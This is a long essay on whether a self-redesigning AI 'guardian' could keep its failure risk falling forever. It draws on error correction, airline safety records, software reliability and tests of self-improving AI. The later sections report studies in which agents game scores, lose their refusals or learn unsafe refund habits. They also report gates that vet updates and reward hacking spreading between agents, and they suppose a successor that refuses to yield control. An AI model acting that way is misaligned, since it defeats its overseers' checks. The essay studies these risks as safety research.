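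The device that counts the votes can fail too. The mathematician John von Neumann addressed this problem in the 1950s for circuits made entirely of unreliable parts. The blog post *Increasingly bizarre typos?* summarises the kind of result that followed, in which error correction can bring the whole computation's error rate exponentially close to zero with a moderate amount of extra work, provided each part's error rate is below some threshold.

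In *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*, Gács proves that cellular automata, which are arrays of simple identical cells that update according to their neighbours' states, can store information reliably even though every cell makes random errors at a rate that never falls. He notes that running two computers and comparing them from time to time won't keep information safe for long, because both will probably develop faults between comparisons, so every part of the machine has to keep correcting errors.

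Simple voting among neighbours isn't always enough either. Errors sometimes form a large island by chance, and in a one-dimensional array, the states of the cells near the island's edge don't show which side is wrong. Gács solves this by organising the cells into blocks, each of which behaves like one cell of a second, more reliable array. Blocks of those cells form a third array, and so on. If damage has a probability of ε at one level, its probability at the next is about ε². Starting from one in a thousand, that gives one in a million, then one in a trillion. An infinite array of this kind can store a bit forever.

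This is a real proof that endless reliability doesn't require ever-better parts. But it makes assumptions that a guardian may not meet:

- The array is infinite. A finite array with noise in every cell eventually forgets everything, although its memory can last for a time that grows exponentially with its size.
- The errors are transient. They change the state of a cell but not the rule it follows. A bad redesign changes the rule, and the cells would then carry out the wrong rule reliably.
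- Large groups of errors are very rare. An event that damages the whole array at once is a common-mode failure, and the proof gives no protection against it.

### Could error correction keep an AI's aims fixed?

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and lock in* that digital error correction could preserve an AI's aims for millions or billions of years. Past rulers and founders could leave only writings and successors, and both are open to reinterpretation. An institution with AGI could store complete minds that understood its purpose, then start one up and consult it whenever a difficult case arose. *Weak point in most important century lock in* describes the basic method as keeping several copies of anything important and using them to undo any change.

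Storing data reliably seems to take only a few extra copies. Suppose each bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping each day. A single unprotected bit would have only about a 0.4% chance of staying unchanged for a billion years. Now suppose a computer keeps five copies of every bit and resets them each day to the majority value. If the errors are independent and the resetting is perfect, a whole petabyte has a 99.99% chance of lasting a billion years without a mistake, and an even chance of lasting about 7 trillion years. With seven copies, it would last roughly 20 billion times longer.

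Protecting data from fires and earthquakes requires copies in different places. If each of five sites had a 0.1% chance of being destroyed each day, and the others could replace it within a day, the data would have about a 99.96% chance of surviving for a billion years. The full scheme would need 25 petabytes of storage to protect one petabyte of data. Storing 25 times as much would be expensive for all of a civilisation's data, but not for the few files that define a guardian's aims.

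The more serious objections would remain even if storage were perfect. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that error correction guarantees only that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly. An AI's aims can change even when every bit is correct, because it has to learn about the world, and what it learns may affect what it wants. This would be less of a problem if its aims were in a separate file that learning never touched, but human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and an AI's may be too.

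They propose that the institution could often reset its AI systems to a tested state and have less experienced systems supervise those that had learned more. For an important decision, it could also start many copies of the original mind, explain the situation to each in a different way, and see whether they agreed. A majority vote would then remove random drift. But the copies would have to learn about a new world before they could judge it, and if the facts they needed would change every copy's aims in the same direction, they would all drift together.

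An institution that feared drift could refuse to consider disturbing ideas, or halt philosophical and technological progress altogether. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that if it stopped technological progress too early, it might be unable to leave the Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable. It would then have reduced its risk of drift while accepting a higher state risk.

It can also be unclear what counts as an error. A flipped bit is easy to define, but *Increasingly bizarre typos?* points out that the concept of error becomes fuzzy for a mind that reasons as people do. If a guardian changes its view of what protecting civilisation requires, it may have drifted or corrected a mistake, and a system that undoes every change will undo the corrections too.

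Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call the argument about preserving information solid and are less certain about preventing drift. Leaving alien civilisations aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. Their argument makes a strong case that random hardware errors need not be a lasting source of state risk for a guardian. Backup copies do much less to reduce step risk, because comparing a redesign with the old version shows only that the two differ, not whether the redesign is safe.

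### Physical limits on forever

Even if the number of copies grows only logarithmically, continuing forever requires unlimited matter. Sandberg and Armstrong observe that a guardian can't spread faster than light, so its copies can increase at most with the cube of time, which is far faster than it needs. The accelerating expansion of the universe sets a stricter limit, because it will eventually carry distant galaxies out of reach. *AGI and lock in* cites a prediction that in about 150 billion years, a civilisation will be able to travel to only a few dozen of the nearest galaxies. The number of copies therefore has a maximum, so even perfectly independent copies will one day all fail at the same time.

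A thousand independent copies, each with a 1% risk of failure per century, would last about 10²⁰⁰⁰ centuries on average. Long before then, the guardian would probably run out of usable energy or of matter stable enough to store information. Sandberg and Armstrong call the instability of matter the ultimate common-mode risk.

Memory needs energy because correcting an error is irreversible and releases heat. Gács notes that this rules out a three-dimensional array of unlimited size, since every cell would need its own route for heat to escape. The guardian can't avoid the problem by using only reversible steps. *Reversible cellular automata in presence of noise rapidly forget everything* (2021) reports that such arrays soon lose their memory when there is noise. If the supply of usable energy is finite, any guardian can keep correcting its errors for only a finite time.

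Vacuum decay is a more exotic limit. Empty space may be only metastable, meaning that its fields could drop to a lower-energy state. If that happened anywhere, a bubble of the new state would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. A guardian would get almost no warning and, as far as anyone knows, could do nothing to make spontaneous decay less likely.

In *Scale-invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model*, Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz (2017) calculated the rate of vacuum decay from the Standard Model, the current theory of particle physics. They estimated the lifetime of the universe at 10¹⁶¹ years, with 95% confidence that it is more than 10⁶⁵ years. The central estimate applies to a region about 10¹⁶¹ light years across, far larger than any guardian could occupy. For a guardian, their more useful figure is the chance that a bubble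 would have formed close enough to reach us by now, about one in 10⁶⁰⁶ for the whole history of the universe. That averages about one in 10⁶¹⁶ per year.

If the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, bubbles that form far enough away will never arrive, so the yearly risk should stay roughly constant. Even a minimum risk this low rules out endless survival. Colonies too far apart for one bubble to reach them all would only delay the end, because their number would be finite and none could replace one that was destroyed. However, the total risk over the 10¹⁰⁰ years in Example B would be only about one in 10⁵¹⁶.

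Physicists don't know whether this floor exists. Andreassen and colleagues found that the data available in 2017 excluded a completely stable vacuum with about 99% confidence, assuming the Standard Model holds at energies far beyond any experiment. *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026) makes the same assumption but finds that the answer depends on how physicists determine the top quark's mass. Two current values lie close to the boundary between stable and metastable, and a third is well inside the metastable range. Undiscovered particles could make the vacuum stable, or make it decay much sooner.

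In *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) asked 105 experts how likely it is that the vacuum is metastable, and 20 replied. Their average estimate was 45.6%, but individual answers ranged from about 0 to 95%, and several people chose 50% because they thought nobody could know. Anyone who accepts the average should give a guardian at most about a 54% chance of surviving forever, however well it is designed.

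The survey also asked whether arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger the decay of a metastable vacuum. Eleven of the twenty respondents said there was no chance, often arguing that the hot early universe would already have triggered it, while five put the probability at 90% or more. If those five are right, a guardian could reduce this part of the risk by stopping anyone from building the necessary equipment, such as a particle accelerator with the radius of the Sun, which was one suggestion.

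## What the safety records of improving technologies show

Vacuum decay and the end of usable energy would limit a guardian only in the very remote future. Long before then, its risk has to fall quickly and keep falling. People have improved some technologies for decades while counting their failures, and the airline record is one of the best.

### Fifty years of airline safety

In *Airline safety* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT measured the risk of flying as passenger deaths per boarding. Their data came from the Flight Safety Foundation, the World Bank and the International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines. Barnett prefers this measure to deaths per mile or per hour because it gives the chance that someone holding a boarding pass will die on the flight. The count includes deaths from deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

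According to MIT News' *Study*, a summary of the paper, the risk fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. That is a 39-fold drop, or about 7% a year, so the risk halved roughly every nine years. It fell by a factor of 1.7 between some periods and 2.9 between others.

The trend doesn't seem to come only from traffic moving to safer countries. In 2018–2022, the risk was about 1 in 80 million in the two safest groups of countries, and 36.5 times as high in the remaining countries as in the safest group. But according to an MIT News article on an earlier study by Barnett, even the higher-risk countries had become safer than the leading ones were a few decades before.

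Successive aircraft designs are the closest parallel in this record to a guardian's redesigns. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides jets into four generations. Its last ten-year average for each generation was 2.45 fatal accidents per million flights for the first, 1.11 for the second, 0.14 for the third and 0.04 for the fourth, so the rate fell by more than half with each new generation.

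Those averages come from late in each generation's record, after engineers had found many of the early faults. A new model can be much more dangerous at first. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists two 737 MAX aircraft destroyed in fatal accidents. New flight-control software that pushed the nose down was a major cause of both crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Regulators grounded the aircraft and Boeing changed the software before the 737 MAX flew again, but civilisation would not get a second chance after a comparable mistake in a guardian.

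### Risk per flight and risk per year

A guardian's survival depends on its total risk each year, which is the risk per use multiplied by the number of uses. If the risk per use falls by a fraction a each year and the number of uses grows by a fraction g, each year's total risk is (1 − a)(1 + g) times the previous year's. The sum of these yearly risks over an endless future is finite only if that product is below one.

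This table combines Barnett and Reig Torra's risks with Airbus's figures for the number of jet flights in one year in or near each period. The last column shows the product of the two relative to the first row.

| Period | Death risk per boarding | Jet flights a year | Risk × flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | 8.3 million (1975) | 100% |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 11.2 million (1985) | 63% |
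| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 15.8 million (1995) | 51% |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 23.3 million (2005) | 36% |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 30.7 million (2015) | 16% |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 35.2 million (2025) | 11% |

The risk per boarding fell 39-fold, but the total risk fell only about ninefold because the number of flights more than quadrupled. The ninefold figure is approximate because it ignores changes in the number of passengers per flight. Direct counts of deaths show a similar fall. Cirium's *Flying safer than ever* reports that about 1,000 passengers a year used to die in airliner accidents. The average fell to 680 in the 2000s, 304 in the 2010s and about 137 in the five years to 2024.

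Boeing's figures show the same effect over a shorter time. The fatal accident rate was 60% lower in the last decade than in the decade before, while departures rose by 22%. The number of fatal accidents fell by about 50%, which matches the arithmetic (0.4 × 1.22 ≈ 0.49).

Airbus expects passenger traffic to grow by about 3.6% a year in the long run. If boardings grow at that rate and the risk per boarding keeps falling by 7% a year, expected deaths will fall by about 3.7% a year. Total expected deaths over an endless future would then be about 27 times the present yearly number. If the risk per boarding fell by less than about 3.5% a year, the total would be infinite.

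The margin may already be narrower. IATA (2026) reports one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, so the accident rate fell by about 5% a year. If that continued, the total number of future fatal accidents would be about 60 times the present yearly number.

Even the more hopeful total would be far too high for a guardian. IATA counted an average of six fatal accidents a year in 2021–2025. If that number fell by 3.7% a year, airlines could expect about 164 more fatal accidents, and the chance of never having another would be about one in 10⁷¹. Airline safety has improved at the kind of rate that keeps the expected number of future accidents finite, but it started from too high a level of risk.

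A guardian's "uses" could be the threats it faces or the dangerous experiments it supervises. If the number of uses doubled every century, a risk per use of 1%/n² in century n would still add up to infinity. To keep the total finite, the risk per use would have to more than halve each century.

### Has the improvement stopped?

Airline safety may be levelling off. In IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026), the five-year average of fatality risk fell from 0.21 per million flights in 2016 to 0.12 in 2019, and was still 0.12 in 2025. This measure counts an accident that kills everyone on board as one and an accident that kills half of them as a half. The five-year average for all accidents has also stayed close to 1.3 per million flights since 2021.

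*Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*, from the UN's aviation agency (ICAO), gives a similar impression. There were 65 deaths per billion passengers in 2024 (about 1 in 15 million) and 78 in 2025 (about 1 in 13 million). If the risk had kept falling by 7% a year since 2018–2022, it would have been about 1 in 20 million by 2025.

But fatal accidents are now so rare that a few can hide the trend. One crash accounted for 260 of the deaths in 2025. At six fatal accidents a year, there are about 30 in five years. Another five years of improvement at 7% a year would reduce that to about 21 for the same number of flights, but two such counts could easily differ by seven by chance.

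Accident figures also depend on definitions. Airbus counts three fatal accidents for 2025, partly because it leaves out the crash that killed 260 people until investigators establish the cause. Learmount counts eleven in *Forty-five years of airline safety analysis*. IATA's accident rate includes any accident that does more than $1 million of damage, a threshold that hasn't changed since 2005, so inflation makes the rate look worse over time.

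People have mistaken a temporary pause in safety improvements for a permanent limit before. FlightGlobal once reported that airline safety had stopped improving in 2003, but the risk per boarding in 2008–2017 was about a third of the previous decade's.

Romney Duffey and John Saull argue in *Managing Risk* (2008) that accident rates do have a floor. They propose that industries learn in proportion to how far they are above it:

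dλ/dε = −k(λ − λₘ),

where λ is the accident rate, ε is accumulated experience, k is a constant and λₘ is the lowest rate that people can reach. The excess over λₘ shrinks exponentially, but λₘ itself remains, because people never stop making mistakes. If they are right, no amount of experience would make the total risk finite.

The airline record can't show whether the risk has a floor. A floor of 1 in 100 million per boarding would account for only about 14% of the risk in 2018–2022, too little to see in such irregular data. An automated guardian might avoid some human errors, but it would have other sources of error.

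A new kind of danger can also appear outside the trend. Barnett and Reig Torra estimate that the spread of Covid-19 on aircraft led to about 4,760 deaths worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022, about seven times Cirium's count of passengers who died in airliner accidents in the five years to 2024. They report these deaths separately, which makes sense when measuring how well airlines prevent crashes, but a guardian's total risk has to include threats that nobody was measuring.

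### Three models of software repair

Software engineers have studied falling failure rates more formally. They run a program until it fails, repair the fault and run it again. Reliability-growth models describe how failures become rarer as this continues. These models use the cumulative failure function, m(t), which *Software Reliability Theory* defines as the expected number of failures up to time t. The failure intensity is the rate at which m(t) grows.

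In the three models below, m(t) works like a cumulative hazard, so a program has a chance of never failing again only if m(t) approaches a finite limit.

- **Goel–Okumoto:** m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)). The program starts with about a faults, all equally easy to find, and each repair removes one. The failure intensity falls exponentially and the total is finite. This suits the testing of a finished program with a fixed stock of faults.
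- **Musa–Okumoto:** m(t) = (1/θ) × ln(1 + λ₀θt), where λ₀ is the starting intensity. Each repair reduces the intensity by the same proportion, because the faults that cause the most trouble tend to appear first. The intensity eventually falls like 1/t, so the total is infinite. This suits programs with some faults that show up far more often than others.
- **Duane/Crow:** m(t) = κt^β, with β between 0 and 1 if the system is improving. The intensity falls like 1/t^(1−β), which is slower than 1/t, so the total is infinite. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, found this pattern in the 1960s in machines under development. HBK's *Practical Methods for Analyzing the Reliability of Repairable Systems* credits Crow with extending the model to data from many systems in 1974, and applies it to the cost of maintaining a fleet.

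*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses data from an experiment in which one program was repeatedly repaired. The program's chance of failing on each input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. On a line fitted to the data, each repair cut the chance of failure to about a quarter of what it had been. The failure rate therefore falls exponentially with the number of repairs. But each new fault also takes about four times as long to find as the last, so the failure rate falls only like 1/t with testing time t, as in the Musa–Okumoto model.

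A short record often can't show which model is right. Suppose a program fails 100 times in its first year of testing and is failing at a rate of 50 times a year by the end. All three models can match those two numbers exactly:

| Expected failures | Goel–Okumoto | Musa–Okumoto | Duane/Crow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six months | 65 | 68 | 71 |
| First year | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Second year | 28 | 37 | 41 |
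| Years 2 to 10 | 40 | 132 | 216 |
| Years 2 to 100 | 40 | 275 | 900 |
| All years after the first | 40 | infinite | infinite |

Chance alone would typically change the six-month count by about five failures, nearly the whole difference between the lowest and highest predictions. The Goel–Okumoto and Musa–Okumoto predictions never differ by much more than five failures during the first year, even though, of the two models, only Goel–Okumoto implies a finite total.

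Engineers usually choose among such models by how well they fit and predict failure data. Ullah, Morisio and Vetro’ compared eight of them, including Goel–Okumoto and Musa–Okumoto, on fifty sets of failure data from system tests, software in use and open-source projects. This is a sensible way to decide when a product is ready to release, but it can't establish what happens after the data end. Ten years of testing would easily separate the three curves in the table, but a program could follow the Goel–Okumoto curve for those ten years and still contain a few faults that each cause a failure once in a thousand years.

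### Rare faults and faulty repairs

Faults that rare are common in large programs. In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Edward Adams found that about a third of the faults in the IBM software he studied were so rare that each would cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use on a single machine. IBM could find them because so many customers were running the same software.

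Together, 300 of these faults would make a program fail about once every 17 years. Removing any one would hardly help, and finding most of them by testing a single copy would take thousands of years. A guardian that had fixed every fault it had noticed could still have many like these.

Repairs also introduce new faults. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin and colleagues sampled repairs made to large operating systems after their release and found that about 15% to 24% were themselves faulty.

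Repairing a rare fault can therefore be worse than leaving it. If a fault causes one failure every 5,000 years, and repairing it has a 15% chance of adding a fault that causes one every 50 years, the repair adds, on average, 15 times as much risk as it removes. Redesigns in Example B likewise became less worthwhile because each left less risk for the next one to remove.

The total number of failures can be finite when some repairs add new faults. If one repair in five adds a new fault like the one it removes, a program that starts with 100 faults will fail about 125 times before the last one is gone. But if new features add ten faults a year, and each fault remains until it causes a failure, the program will eventually fail about ten times a year even if every repair is perfect, and the total will grow without limit. To keep its failure rate falling, a guardian that keeps redesigning itself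 would have to add fewer and fewer dangerous faults each time.

### Learning without surviving a failure

Airlines and software companies learned much of what they know from failures they survived. Boeing counts 645 fatal accidents and 1,574 others involving commercial jets since 1959. Many safety measures were responses to particular kinds of accident. For example, Airbus reports that fatal accidents in which crews flew a working aircraft into the ground or water were 87% less frequent in third-generation jets than in second-generation ones. It attributes much of the improvement to better navigation displays and terrain warnings.

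A guardian can't learn this way, because its first failure is irreversible. In the Musa–Okumoto model, a program improves only when someone repairs it after a failure. If the first failure ended everything, the failure rate would never fall below its starting level, and the guardian would be certain to fail eventually. Its designers therefore can't assume that it will follow an ordinary reliability-growth curve.

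The guardian might learn from near misses instead. Suppose it expects its first dangerous incident after about a year, and what it learns from each incident it survives makes the next one four times rarer, roughly as in Butler and Finelli's example. It would have about 15 incidents in a billion years. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, the guardian would have about a 98.5% chance of surviving that long.

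The guardian would still be certain to fail eventually, like the earlier one whose emergencies became rarer but no less dangerous. To avoid this, it would have to improve fast enough at surviving incidents, or learn enough from them that only a finite number ever happened.

Airline safety offers some evidence that people can keep learning as accidents become rare. Searle (2026) points out in *The Safety Paradox* that accident reports used to be one of the biggest sources of improvement. Airlines had one accident per 268,703 flights in 2005 and about one per 760,000 in 2025, so each year's flying now produces fewer of these reports. Fatal accidents still became rarer over those two decades.

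Airlines also share reports of incidents that don't lead to accidents. In IATA's incident database, reports of false satellite-navigation signals nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, so airlines and governments can learn of the danger before it kills anyone.

People can learn from near misses only about dangers that give some warning, and only if someone investigates. According to IATA, countries completed just 63% of the accident reports they owed for 2019–2023. A guardian could investigate every incident far more thoroughly, but a fatal flaw that had never caused an incident would leave it nothing to investigate.

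### A billion hours without a failure

If a guardian can't wait for failures, its designers could try to show by testing that failures are extremely rare. For a system with a constant failure rate λ, the chance of seeing no failures in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below one failure per billion hours, the designers would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure.

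Boeing puts the total flying time of the world's commercial jets since 1959 at 1.97 billion hours. Three billion hours is about one and a half times that total, and commercial jets would take 38 years to fly it at the 2025 rate of 78.3 million hours a year.

Butler and Finelli consider an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail about once in ten billion hours. Seeing one failure would take about 1.1 million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

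Reliability-growth models don't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli extended the trends from six experimental programs to see how many faults engineers would have to remove to reach this target. For the program in the earlier example, they would have to remove 23, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. The corresponding figures for the other five programs range from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These calculations assume that the trend continues to the target, which only testing could confirm.

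Testing is much easier if a system makes decisions rarely and its testers can simulate them quickly. A system that received one input a month could reach the same target in 16 days of testing, by Butler and Finelli's formula, if each test took a tenth of a second. This could help a guardian, which could simulate millions of rare emergencies. But the testers would need to know the right response to each one, and the simulations would have to include the kinds of emergency that occur in reality.

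Redesigns are just as hard to test. The designers in Example A would need about 300 million successful trials to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that redesign 20 met its target of about one in 100 million. Every trial would have to be realistic enough to reveal a fatal flaw.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If someone starts with almost no idea of a system's failure rate and then sees it work for t hours without failing, the chance that it will work for another s hours is

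t/(t + s).

One formula, which like Sozou's assumes a constant but unknown hazard, gives a system that has worked for a thousand hours an even chance of working for a thousand more. It would give a guardian that had survived 100 centuries an even chance of surviving another 100 and a 10% chance of surviving another 900. Both formulas give no chance of surviving forever.

Engineers can also judge a system's reliability from how it was designed and checked, and from formal proofs about parts of it. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could justify the extremely low failure rates some systems require. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood again concludes that the levels of reliability people can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

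*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but acknowledges that it is very hard to show extremely high reliability this way. The paper also quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as the rate at which testers find defects, because the available methods didn't produce trustworthy results.

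A failure rate can be very low even if nobody can prove it in advance. Fourth-generation jets rely on computers to interpret the pilot's control inputs, and they have the lowest accident rates of any generation. The evidence comes from decades of airline flights, in which a few of these jets crashed.

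## What experiments and successive releases of AI systems show

AI systems have a much shorter record than jets, but some already change their own design, test the result and build on it, which is part of what a guardian would have to do. Researchers can take such a system through dozens of changes in a few weeks and measure its errors along the way.

### A program that rewrites its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests in place of the Gödel machine's proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started it with a single coding agent, made of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round has three steps:

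1. The system picks an earlier version of the agent from an archive, favouring versions that score well and have produced few offspring.
2. That version reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code.
3. The new version attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

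After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test built from real software projects, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements also carried over when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original language model. With it, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems and the best one solved 59.5%.

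The agent rewrote its tools and working methods, but not its underlying language model or the rules for choosing parent versions and maintaining the archive. Zhang and colleagues ran every version in isolation and found no harmful behaviour. They warn that such a loop could amplify misalignment over generations if the tests leave out safety. In a separate experiment on reducing false statements, one version's score rose without real improvement.

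Progress depended on recovering from bad changes. Two ancestors of the best agent, produced in rounds 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents, but their descendants improved. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive of earlier versions, so that the system always modified its latest version, one poor change made later progress harder. A guardian could also keep an archive and test unpromising designs in isolation. But the archive would not help if a bad successor had already taken control and refused to give it up.

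An agent's score also only weakly predicts how well its descendants will do. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found correlations of 0.27 to 0.44 between the scores that guided two earlier systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the later success of each agent's descendants. Their own system judges an agent by the average results of all its descendants so far, which raised the correlations to 0.63 and 0.78. It found a better agent in less than half the computing time.

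A guardian's successor could therefore pass every test and still be worse than its predecessor at designing the next version. To detect this, the gate would have to let the successor design further successors in isolation and test those too.

### Safety across rounds of self-improvement

These coding experiments measured ability. Other researchers have measured whether systems stay safe as they improve themselves.

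In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied systems that retrain themselves, save memories, write their own tools or reorganise their working steps. In one experiment, a coding agent worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and saved notes on strategies that had worked. In another, a system spent 20 rounds searching for a better way to organise its coding work.

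In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) trained three small language models for 500 steps on problems the models had generated themselves.

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, trained models to answer as they would if they had seen an extra, harmless cue, such as a word of praise. Each new version then taught the next. The training used 20 harmful requests, all of which the original models handled safely.

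All three teams then gave their systems harmful requests and counted the refusals.

| Experiment | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues: agent that saves notes | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Shao and colleagues: system that reorganises its work | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Liu and colleagues: three self-trained models | 96–99% | 70–75% |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues: Phi-4 14B | 74% | 6% |
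| Abdel Sadek and colleagues: Qwen3 14B | 69% | 3% |

Refusals fell in every row, but the rows can't be compared with one another because the teams used different requests. The last two rows are close to the worst case, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported the version that scored as most harmful among those that still gave coherent answers. The models kept their skill at mathematics and at following instructions, so ordinary ability tests would have missed the change.

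Safety can decline gradually or suddenly. Shao and colleagues tested self-trained models every ten steps for 200 steps and found that safety fell steadily. They also simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds. The agent behaved safely until, between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with good ratings, and its rate of unsafe answers jumped. A guardian that checked itself regularly could catch a steady decline early, but it could not have predicted the jump from the fifty safe rounds that came first.

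*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that agents also became less safe when they learned only from harmless experience, over as many as 800 steps. Giving them examples of refusals made them safer, but they then refused too many harmless requests.

Small losses in safety add up if they never shrink. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, calculates that an agent that loses 1% of its compliance with safety rules in each generation loses about 40% after 50 generations. If the loss halved with each generation instead, the total would never exceed 2%. The survey also gives a reason to expect the losses to continue. Safety takes effort, and a process that rewards only performance tends to remove anything that takes extra effort.

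Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen3 and found that compliance with harmful requests rose more in larger models. In the largest, with 32 billion parameters, it rose by 64 percentage points. They suggest that larger models respond more strongly to the cue, which slightly changes how an answer begins, and that each round of training amplifies the change. This evidence comes from one family of fairly small models, but it counts against assuming that a guardian's aims become more stable as it becomes more intelligent.

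Most of these systems had nothing in their training to preserve safety, so the experiments show only what can happen without such protection. Simple remedies helped a little. When Shao and colleagues told the note-taking agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules, its refusal rate recovered from 54.4% to 66.9%.

Liu and colleagues had more success by protecting part of the model during training. They identified the internal features that cause refusals, less than 2% of the total. Switching them off in one model cut its refusal rate from 96.2% to 48.7%, while switching off randomly chosen features had no such effect. When training held these features close to their original values, refusals stayed above 95% and the models improved at reasoning as much as before. This also worked in longer runs of up to 5,000 steps.

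Holding a feature in place is a promising way to stop a system from getting worse, but it only preserves the original error rate, and a guardian needs its risk to keep falling. A successor with a new architecture might not have the same features, so its designers would have to find the corresponding ones before they could protect them.

### Checking each change before keeping it

A gate can prevent much of this damage, but not when safe and unsafe updates look identical to it. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studied such updates. In one simulated world, an agent has to reach a goal without disturbing the sushi on a conveyor belt. Four updates earned the same score in the same number of moves, but two displaced the sushi. A gate that measures only the score and the number of moves has to treat all four alike, however strict it is.

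Duan and colleagues' gate searches for an alternative update that gets the same results by behaving differently. It runs both updates from the same starting point and uses a language model to judge whether the proposed one is less safe. The researchers took 464 starting programs through ten rounds of self-updates. The comparison reduced the share of programs that accepted at least one harmful update from 47.4% with the original gate to 0.86% (4 out of 464), and the gate still accepted about 90% of the safe updates.

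If the risk was the same in every round, it was about 6.2% per round with the original gate and 0.09% with the comparison. A program would have an even chance of accepting a harmful update within about 11 rounds with the original gate and about 800 with the better one. If the better gate worked as well on the guardian in Example A, the guardian would have about a 98% chance of accepting no harmful change in its first 24 redesigns. But if the risk stayed at 0.09% over an endless series of redesigns, the guardian would be certain to accept a harmful change eventually.

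The gain was much smaller in a more realistic setting. Duan and colleagues used the new gate to choose which memories a customer-service agent should keep. The agent broke its rules in 34 of 176 conversations, compared with 40 with the original gate, a difference that could be due to chance.

More capable judges did much better. In the simulated worlds, Duan and colleagues asked nine language models to rate the risk of each update on its own. GPT-4.1 rated a harmful update as riskier than a safe one 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 did so 99.4% of the time. This is good evidence that a guardian's gate could improve as the guardian becomes more intelligent. But all nine models judged the same updates, whereas a guardian's successors would become harder to judge as the guardian got better at judging.

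Checking changes one at a time can also miss dangerous combinations. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) points out that skills that are harmless individually can do harm together. An agent with 100 skills has 4,950 pairs to check, and adding one more skill creates another 100. The paper proposes keeping each new skill out of the agent's decisions until it passes a series of increasingly strict checks.

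### A safety core that survived six releases

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, July 2026) reports the longest-running test of a fixed gate. It follows one piece of software for running AI agents through six releases after its initial development. The developers had to write the acceptance tests for each new ability before building it. The central rule is that no action can affect the outside world without a single-use permit from a control layer. The system may make its own rules stricter, but only a person can approve a looser one, and the system can't edit the part that judges its changes.

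Soni checked the permit rule in a simplified model with 291 possible states, and the rule held in every one. Soni also ran the checker on deliberately broken models to make sure it could detect violations, and it flagged all of them. Over the six releases, the software gained memory, tool use, teams of agents and the ability to improve itself, and the number of tests grew from 122 to 563. The original safety rules held in every release without modification. In one run, the system's changes raised a small model's accuracy from 20% to 70%. The gate rejected one proposal that only made the model more confident and another that made it less accurate.

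This resembles what a guardian would need, since the system's abilities grew while the rules limiting its actions stayed the same. But a permit system doesn't ensure that the actions it allows are wise. The part that scores an action's risk is learned from data, and Soni's exhaustive check doesn't cover it. Soni also graded the system himself and says the result is "not a proof about all futures".

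Six successes are weak statistical evidence. Even if each release had a 39% chance of breaking the rules, all six would still follow them about 5% of the time. The design is a better reason for confidence, because a small part that never changes is easier to check than a whole system that does.

### Cheating that spreads between copies

A guardian that relied on many copies would need their errors to be independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether AI agents that share their work make independent errors. Across 17 experiments, 20,111 agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An agent could pass the faulty test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. It could instead submit honest work that failed the test, or report the fault.

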